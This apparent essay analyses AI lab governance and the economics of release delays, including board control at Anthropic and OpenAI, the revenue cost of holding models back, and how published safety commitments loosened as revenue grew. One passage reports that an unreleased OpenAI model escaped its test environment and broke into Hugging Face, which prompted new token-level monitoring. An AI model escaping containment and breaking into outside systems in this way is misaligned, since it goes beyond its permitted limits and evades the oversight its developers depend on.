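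Anthropic added its main safeguard in the same year. When it closed a funding round in May 2023, it created a special class of stock, Class T, for a new body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic explains in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trust has no owners or beneficiaries who profit from it. At first it chose one of five directors, and it was to gain a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Raising money therefore increased the trust's power, whereas OpenAI's big funding rounds pressured its nonprofit to give up power.

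### Who votes at Anthropic

The votes that elect Anthropic's directors depend on five classes of stock, which the company described in its S-1. Its status as a public benefit corporation does not determine who elects them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
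| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If the founders vote together, they can win any general shareholder vote, so they can choose three directors but not a majority of the board.

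The founders' extra votes are new. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted them as protection against pressure from outside shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of Class A votes favored a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would also count in favor, and it would pass. Public investors can therefore decide a question when the founders are split.

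The founders' votes no longer depend on their wealth. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the price Anthropic later set. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and they will keep control after doing so. The Class F share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how Anthropic's board will divide into three groups, whose members serve three-year terms, once the Class F share is gone. A hostile investor would then need several elections to win all the seats that shareholders fill, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

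The trust is harder to assess. Its trustees appoint their own successors, can serve any number of one-year terms, and have no financial stake in Anthropic. In late October its members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security; and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, though two have worked on national security.

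*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be right if the trust acts through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a study of the company's legal documents shortly before the listing, reports that the trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

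The trust's directors also lacked a majority on the board at that time. Jay Kreps, one of the four, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he could have won a vote against all the trust's directors unless he had a conflict of interest.

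People outside the trust can also change its powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could do so without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. If he is right, the employees' consent is an important check on the founders, and the trust is less independent than its four board seats suggest.

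### Going public and staying private

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 and sold 956,351,354 of them for about $79.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026). News reports gave a figure of $81.3 billion, which also includes shares sold by existing holders. The banks then used an option to buy more, so by the close of the sale on November 20 Anthropic had sold a total of 1,103,351,354 shares for about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

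AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, investors who bought in the public offering own about 6% of Anthropic. They got a claim on future profits but almost no control. Anthropic told them that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Zinner reports that Amazon has a non-voting stake of 14.6% and Google has one of 13.4%.

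The suppliers do have contractual rights, which determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. The listing loosened some of those conditions. Google and the chip maker AMD paid $12.5 billion for their new shares, and this counted towards money they had already promised to provide later. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that $12.5 billion.

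Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders, in a letter to new investors, kept the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that hurt Anthropic's competitive position. They also promised to keep advertising out of Claude, because advertising targets would create pressure to maximize how long people use it. Investors bought the shares anyway, which suggests that a company can raise very large sums without promising to put profit first, at least while its revenue is growing this fast.

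OpenAI put off its IPO until 2027. In June it was considering the delay because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). In September Altman gave a different reason. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the decision to worries about how fast AI was developing.

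Both reasons may be true, but OpenAI was also having trouble raising money. It had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Staying private lets OpenAI avoid publishing quarterly reports, but private investors can still set conditions before they pay, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

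### Whether careful labs should have joined the race

According to Dubach, Anthropic's founders reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful people built it, and that if careful labs stayed away, less careful ones would decide how to develop it. A lab at the frontier can study the newest models, hire leading safety researchers and speak to governments with authority. Rivals may also copy its safety practices, in what Anthropic's founders call a race to the top. Anthropic's S-1 described frontier capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

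A large part of the problem with this argument is that Altman had made almost the same one against Google in 2015. People founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google to lead, and some of them then founded Anthropic because they wanted to develop AI differently. Musk invested in DeepMind, helped found OpenAI and later started xAI. Each new lab hired researchers, raised capital and gave the existing labs another rival.

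The strongest evidence that competition sped up the labs is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within five months, Google had rushed out a competing chatbot and announced the merger of its two main AI research groups. Google had the researchers and chips to build a chatbot earlier, so competition probably changed its timing more than its abilities.

Anthropic's record from the same period is more mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT meant that holding Claude back could no longer slow the race. Anthropic had shown that a lab near the frontier could wait, but its waiting did little to slow its rivals. In spring 2023 it also pitched investors on the danger of being left behind, which would have made a second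 delay harder to justify.

How much Anthropic sped up AI progress depends largely on how replaceable its founders were. If other people would have built similar models a few months later, Anthropic added little speed and gained a good deal of influence. But several of its founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, and few researchers had their experience. Progress might have been noticeably slower if they had gone into policy or university research, but if they had stayed at OpenAI, they would have sped up OpenAI instead.

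Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is probably the best evidence for the founders' side. Only the lab that has a dangerous model can decide to hold it back, and a less careful lab might have released it. But we cannot tell from the decision when another lab would have built such a model if Anthropic had never existed.

Dubach doubts that rivals will keep copying Anthropic, and thinks they have less reason to do so now that it competes with them for the same contracts.

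A lab that must stay at the frontier to have influence cannot slow down much on its own, so it depends on rivals following its example. The more money it raises to stay there, the more it has to earn, and the harder it becomes to stop competing if the strategy is not working.

### Who can choose caution now

At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his managers can delay a model, and ordinary shareholders cannot vote them out for it. If most of the founders agreed, they would defeat any shareholder proposal to hurry. Anthropic's structure therefore protects managers who want to be careful.

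The trust is less reliable if the managers want to hurry and someone else wants to stop them. Its directors could outvote the others and replace the chief executive, but only if all four seats were filled and all four agreed. They would then face the problem that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. Employees who trusted Amodei, or whose savings were in Anthropic shares, could threaten to leave, and several rich companies would gladly hire them.

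OpenAI's Foundation has more direct power, because its safety committee can halt a release. Altman and the company's investors have no formal right to overrule the committee. But the Foundation's board largely overlaps with the company's, and OpenAI still needs outside money.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Hassabis can argue for a delay, but Alphabet's management can refuse. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so together they could choose caution over profit, or profit over caution, even if every other shareholder objected.

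The law gives outsiders little help. Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation put safety ahead of profit, but it also protects them if they make an informed and disinterested decision to do the opposite. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance between safety and profit, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares of Anthropic.

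## How revenue changes the cost of waiting

Anyone who can hold a model back must weigh the cost of delay, which has risen quickly with sales. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Its final third-quarter figure was $16.96 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI had its first $10 billion quarter at the same time.

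| Revenue in 2026 ($ billion) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 10.0 |

The first-quarter figures are calculated from Anthropic's half-year total and OpenAI's reported growth of 18% in the second quarter. The two columns are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through its partners.

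OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with run-rate revenue of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told them a month earlier. Run-rate figures depend heavily on the period and assumptions a company chooses, so quarterly revenue is a better guide to what a lab would lose by waiting.

### What a quarter's delay might cost

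Much of this revenue could disappear as models age. Model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. Those models would keep selling if their successors came out late, but customers would compare them with whatever rivals had released in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model and holds it back for a quarter to run extra tests while its rivals release theirs. Some customers switch to a rival at the start of the quarter and stay away until it ends. Outsiders don't know how many would switch, so the rates in the table are assumptions. The last column starts from Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, about $2.5 billion, and assumes its costs stay the same. The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

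| Assumed share of recent-model revenue that moves to rivals | Sales lost ($ billion) | Adjusted operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none, because every lab waits | about 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 6.8 | −4.2 |

Anthropic would break even at a switching rate of about 19%. The loss depends just as much on how long customers stay away. If they took a year to come back, Anthropic would lose $5.4 billion at a 10% switching rate and $27 billion at 50%.

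This loss is the D in the earlier comparison of lost sales with avoided harm. If R is quarterly revenue, a the share that comes from recent models, q the fraction of that share which moves to rivals, and n the number of quarters customers stay away, then

D = a × q × R × n.

D grows in proportion to revenue if the other three stay the same. At a 10% switching rate, Anthropic would have lost about $46 million in an average quarter of early 2025, and it would now lose about thirty times that. On purely commercial grounds, a safety problem would therefore have to threaten the company with about thirty times as much damage to justify a quarter's delay today as it would have in 2025.

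If every lab waits, q falls close to zero because customers have nowhere better to go. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three model releases on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and found that some releases took users from existing models, while others brought in new use without an obvious fall elsewhere. A joint delay would still cost the labs some revenue by postponing that new use. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and even if new models caused all of that growth, the labs would give up a few months of it but keep their existing customers. They would also need to include the makers of cheap open-weight models, or some customers could switch to those.

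### How readily customers move

Many people already use several labs' models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users in which 82.4% had used two or more AI models in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. The sample was small and probably more interested in technology than the general public. Someone with two subscriptions can move work to the better model in a minute and can also move it back, so a high switching rate does not necessarily mean a lasting loss.

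Payment records are better evidence than surveys because they show how people spent their money. Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They found that paying consumers often cancel or change provider, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). Subscriptions account for only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, though, and a company that has built software around Claude may behave differently from a person paying $20 a month.

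The best public data on business customers come from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American companies. According to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), Anthropic had 41% of the business market in May and OpenAI had 39%, but by August OpenAI was gaining again. Begeek concludes that companies switch models easily, depending on performance, price and rules about data.

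Other evidence suggests that businesses move more slowly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers of hosted open-weight models still used older versions heavily after newer ones came out. A company that has tested a model on its own tasks, adjusted its instructions and worked out the cost has a good reason to keep using it. *State of AI* (2026), which draws on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also identifies groups of early users who stay with a model for a long time. *Demand for LLMs* found that when Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, it mostly displaced use of older versions of Sonnet. That would help explain why so much of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models even if few customers switch from rivals.

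The summer of 2026 offers a rough test. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models lost ground to its competitors' in the third quarter. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable's data-retention rules put some customers off, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%, but that was down from about 144% the quarter before, while OpenAI's growth went from 18% to nearly 50%. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined growth rose from about 13% to 38%.

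A lab that falls behind in a fast-growing market may therefore lose much of its expected growth without losing any of its existing sales. OpenAI's recovery also suggests that the damage from a bad quarter can be temporary. But this wasn't a clean test of switching, because OpenAI both released better models and cut its prices sharply, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown otherwise.

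Price cuts could also hide some of the cost of a delay. A lab with an older model can keep customers by charging less, and the loss then appears as lower revenue per token instead of fewer users. Contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

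The market may not keep growing fast enough to hide such losses. Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, a rate that would compound to about 22% over a year. Kharazian (2026), *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, also warns that cheaper models threaten both labs' revenue growth among businesses. In a slow-growing market, a lab has to win most of its new business from rivals, so a lab that released late would lose more of its existing sales.

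### Fixed bills and shared chips

When Anthropic sells less, almost all of the lost revenue is lost profit, because its costs fall very little. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. It may not save even those 15 cents when it loses a sale, because it owes much of its compute bill whether or not anyone uses the chips.

The company also signed its compute contracts expecting to grow. In a passage Kahn quotes, it told investors that to generate the cash for those commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Even a delay that only kept sales flat would cause trouble if it lasted long. Anthropic has tried to protect itself by offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years and cannot cancel. In June customers still owed it about $10.8 billion under these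 and other contracts, less than its revenue for that quarter.

Hurrying also costs money. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters, faster than its revenue, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed the high price of short-term compute, though it would still have made an operating profit without $2 billion of charges connected with employees' charitable donations. A lab willing to grow more slowly could wait for cheaper long-term capacity.

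Customers and research compete for Anthropic's compute, which the company calls "a single, fungible pool" (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Anthropic reports that demand for compute has usually exceeded its supply. Gan calculates from the company's S-1 that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, the company's own use of Claude and free users. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

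Kahn's figures for Anthropic differ, with $9.7 billion for research compute in the first half of 2026 and the $2.4 billion for customers, a total of $12.1 billion. But Forlini puts all of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, and the first quarter was probably lower. The $9.7 billion therefore seems to include research costs other than compute, which makes Gan's limit of 27% the safer figure.

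Slowing research can free many chips, whereas holding back a finished model frees few because customers keep using the old one. If the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of the year was 27% of its compute spending, other uses took about $6.5 billion. Moving a tenth of that to serving customers would have let Anthropic serve 27% more of them. If enough customers had been waiting to buy at current prices, it would have earned about $4.4 billion more in those six months.

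Anthropic would have earned much less if it had needed to lower prices to attract customers. Gan cites estimates that when tokens become 10% cheaper, people buy only slightly more than 10% more of them, at least in the short run, so revenue barely rises. Anthropic has a history of running short of compute, so for a small shift it could plausibly have avoided cutting prices, but its recent discounts suggest a limit to what customers would buy at full price.

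Gan built a model to find out whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. His imaginary lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. At that pace it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Its compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. If the lab spends x% of its compute on capability research, the number of months T that it needs is given by

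2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Halving the research share to 25% makes T about 22.1. The lab frees a quarter of all its compute and finishes only about four months later, partly because it has more chips by the time it does the later work. Four months might still be enough for a rival to overtake it. These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts.

The answer to Gan's question depends on how each choice would affect customers. Taking chips from customers cuts their service immediately, while taking them from research delays both better models and the chips that the lab could give customers once the research is done. When research has a large share of the compute, losing a little of it causes only a short delay. In Gan's main scenario, research is the better source whenever its share is above 64%. Anthropic put at least 73% of its 2026 compute spending into uses other than paying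 customers, but that includes free users and internal work, so research alone may have had less than 64%. The model also leaves out the lab's own commercial interests, which are probably the main reason a lab's decision would differ from Gan's answer.

### What cash reserves allow

Revenue also helps cover the cost of waiting. A lab that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors to give it more money, and a delayed model makes that harder. Anthropic no longer needs investors' money to fund its operations. Mowshowitz finds that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Accounting rules produced much larger paper losses, mostly because the company's rising value increased the recorded debt on notes that convert into shares. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its stock market listing in November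 added to that with a share sale of $81.3 billion, not counting the extra shares the banks bought later.

Suppose, as a severe case, that Anthropic's sales stopped growing and it lost half of its recent-model revenue for a year. It would take in about $41 billion and owe $70.7 billion for compute, plus around $22 billion in other cash costs if those stayed at their third-quarter level. The shortfall of about $52 billion would use just over a third of the money it had in September, not counting the proceeds of the listing. The company could easily survive a one-quarter delay, but several years like this in a row would be dangerous because its compute bills keep rising.

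OpenAI has less freedom to delay. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, although the loss shrank relative to sales. By November it had completed only the first $11 billion of its new funding round, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That would cover about one quarter's loss. The $122 billion round it closed in March would cover eleven quarters of losses at the same rate if all the money has arrived, so a short delay would not put it out of business either.

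A lower valuation would dilute OpenAI's owners only slightly more. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI has to sell about 1.6% of itself at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and would have to sell 2% if a delay cut the valuation to $1 trillion. The greater danger is that investors might refuse to invest at all, or demand a say in when models come out. A lab with positive cash flow can turn down such terms.

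Going public freed Anthropic from needing another private funding round but exposed it to daily changes in its share price. On the first day, its shares reached $114.99, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, but fell back to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News. That drop took about $360 billion off its market value within hours, though the company itself lost no money. At $95 a share, a delay that lowered the price by just 1% would cost shareholders about $17 billion, more than twice the sales lost in the 50% case. The founders' votes protect them from angry shareholders, but a long fall in the price would still hurt employees who hold shares and make it harder to recruit people.

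### When each effect wins

Economists know this problem from the study of wages. A lawyer whose hourly rate doubles loses twice as much income by taking a day off, which is a reason to work more. But she is also richer and can afford more days off, so we can't predict from her pay alone whether she will work more or less.

The cost of waiting is likely to outweigh the case for caution at a lab when customers leave quickly and stay away, when the market has stopped growing, and when managers care most about growth or the share price. The pressure is even stronger if the lab needs money soon. Anthropic would remain profitable on an adjusted basis throughout a quarter's delay if its switching rate were well below 19%. If the rate were much higher and customers stayed away for a year, any company would find the loss hard to accept unless it was convinced the model was dangerous.

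A lab's reserves are likely to matter more than the revenue it loses by waiting when the delay is short, customers would come back, and a shortage of money was the main thing stopping the lab from waiting. Reserves let managers wait if they already want to, but don't give them a reason to want to.

This makes reserves much more useful for delaying a release than for pacing. A lab can hold back a finished model for three months and keep most of its position. But if it slows its research, a rival may end up with better models and improve them faster too, and the lab cannot easily use cash to make up the lost time. Anthropic has more than enough money to slow down for a while. If Mowshowitz is right that it will do so only with the rest of the industry, lack of money is probably not the reason. Anthropic also has a reason other than lost sales to wait for the other labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard,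 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Better data on switching would settle much of the argument about release delays. The most useful records would cover the same business customers for several months before and after each major release, and show what share of their spending moved to a rival and what share later came back. Spending is a better measure than the number of customers because a few very large users can matter more than thousands of small ones. Analysts would also need to separate the effect of a better model from that of a lower price, perhaps by comparing releases with and without price cuts. Ramp's data could provide some of this information for the American companies that use Ramp, but may miss what large businesses spend on Claude through their cloud providers.

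## What happened to published safety commitments as revenue grew

In 2023, when their revenue was a small fraction of today's, Anthropic and OpenAI each published conditions under which they would hold a model back. In most commitments of this kind, the lab names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards it must have ready before it goes further.

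At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves, and they made no exception for what rivals might do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set safety levels like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude was then at level 2. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). If a model was approaching level 3, the company had to have stronger protections against theft and misuse in place or "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC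 Gamer). This requirement applied whatever other companies did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one area to leave the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But in a footnote it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent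 safeguards.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but with the change so close to the release, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the requirement or relaxing it so the model could meet it.

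*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it could not meet such requirements. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, contains these promises about delay:

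| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
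| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row describes a close race with careless rivals, the situation in which people worry most about competition. The company argues that if it stopped in such a race, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

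The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research doubles the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed while the overall rate of progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

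Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. For less contentious reports, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". It has met some of them early. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

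Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them quietly later. People who had taken the pause commitment as a firm promise had more reason to feel misled, since Anthropic dropped it before anyone saw whether the company would keep it.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still chose to wait in November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company may extend it if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. The delay is short, but it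 is evidence against Mowshowitz's reading in October that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and a different chief executive could have gone ahead without breaking any published promise.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, taking safeguards into account. It committed to release only models rated medium or lower, and to stop developing any model that remained critical.

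OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 to concentrate on three areas, including biological and chemical weapons. The company no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that change. Critics also objected to a new clause about competitors. If another lab released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

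These are real limits, and the duty to announce the change is probably the most useful, because outsiders can check it. OpenAI makes the other judgments itself. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. It was still using the April 2025 version in September, when its *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

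In practice, OpenAI now monitors its models more strictly. In July, one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because the company had underestimated its abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that checks every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the compute bill. It also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*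 (2026).

It is less clear what happened to the staff who apply the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The revised version describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. This condition is broader than OpenAI's, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements only after a rival releases a dangerous system, whereas Google DeepMind could cite a general failure by others to adopt similar rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind strengthened the framework by adding a threshold for models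 that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some large uses of models inside Google.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks, if the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes even this promise depend on rivals, because once another company's model makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely.

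xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version in May and finished it in August. It uses numerical limits. Grok should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. Outsiders can repeat a test like this, so numerical limits make it easy to see whether xAI has kept its promise. The second limit is very loose, though, and xAI could meet it with a model that lies in 49% of cases.

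### Promises that depend on rivals

An unconditional promise requires a lab to hold back a model when its own tests show danger and its safeguards aren't ready. A reviewer with access to the lab can check both. To check a conditional promise, the reviewer also needs to know what other labs have built and how well they protect it, and much of that is secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

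The conditions attached to safety commitments can push labs towards caution as well as away from it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Under that promise, a careful rival would have slowed OpenAI down. The 2025 clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, though never to the rival's level.

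Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is closer to the Charter, but it takes effect only if *all* competitors with similar models are careful. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of producing convincing evidence of good safeguards. The chance that all of them do is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five, so every new lab at the frontier makes the promise less likely to apply. Labs might also wait for each other to go first, even when all of them would accept the same rules.

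The argument for attaching conditions to safety commitments is that one lab's pause prevents little harm if rivals offer equally dangerous models. Anthropic goes further, arguing that one lab pausing while others continue could make the world less safe.

But several labs can use this argument at the same time. If four labs each correctly calculate that their own model adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each might decide that one point is too small to justify stopping while the others continue, even though together they add four points. Requiring approval from the board and the trust forces Anthropic's leaders to defend this reasoning to people who may disagree, but it does not make any other lab slow down.

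### How well the labs have kept their promises

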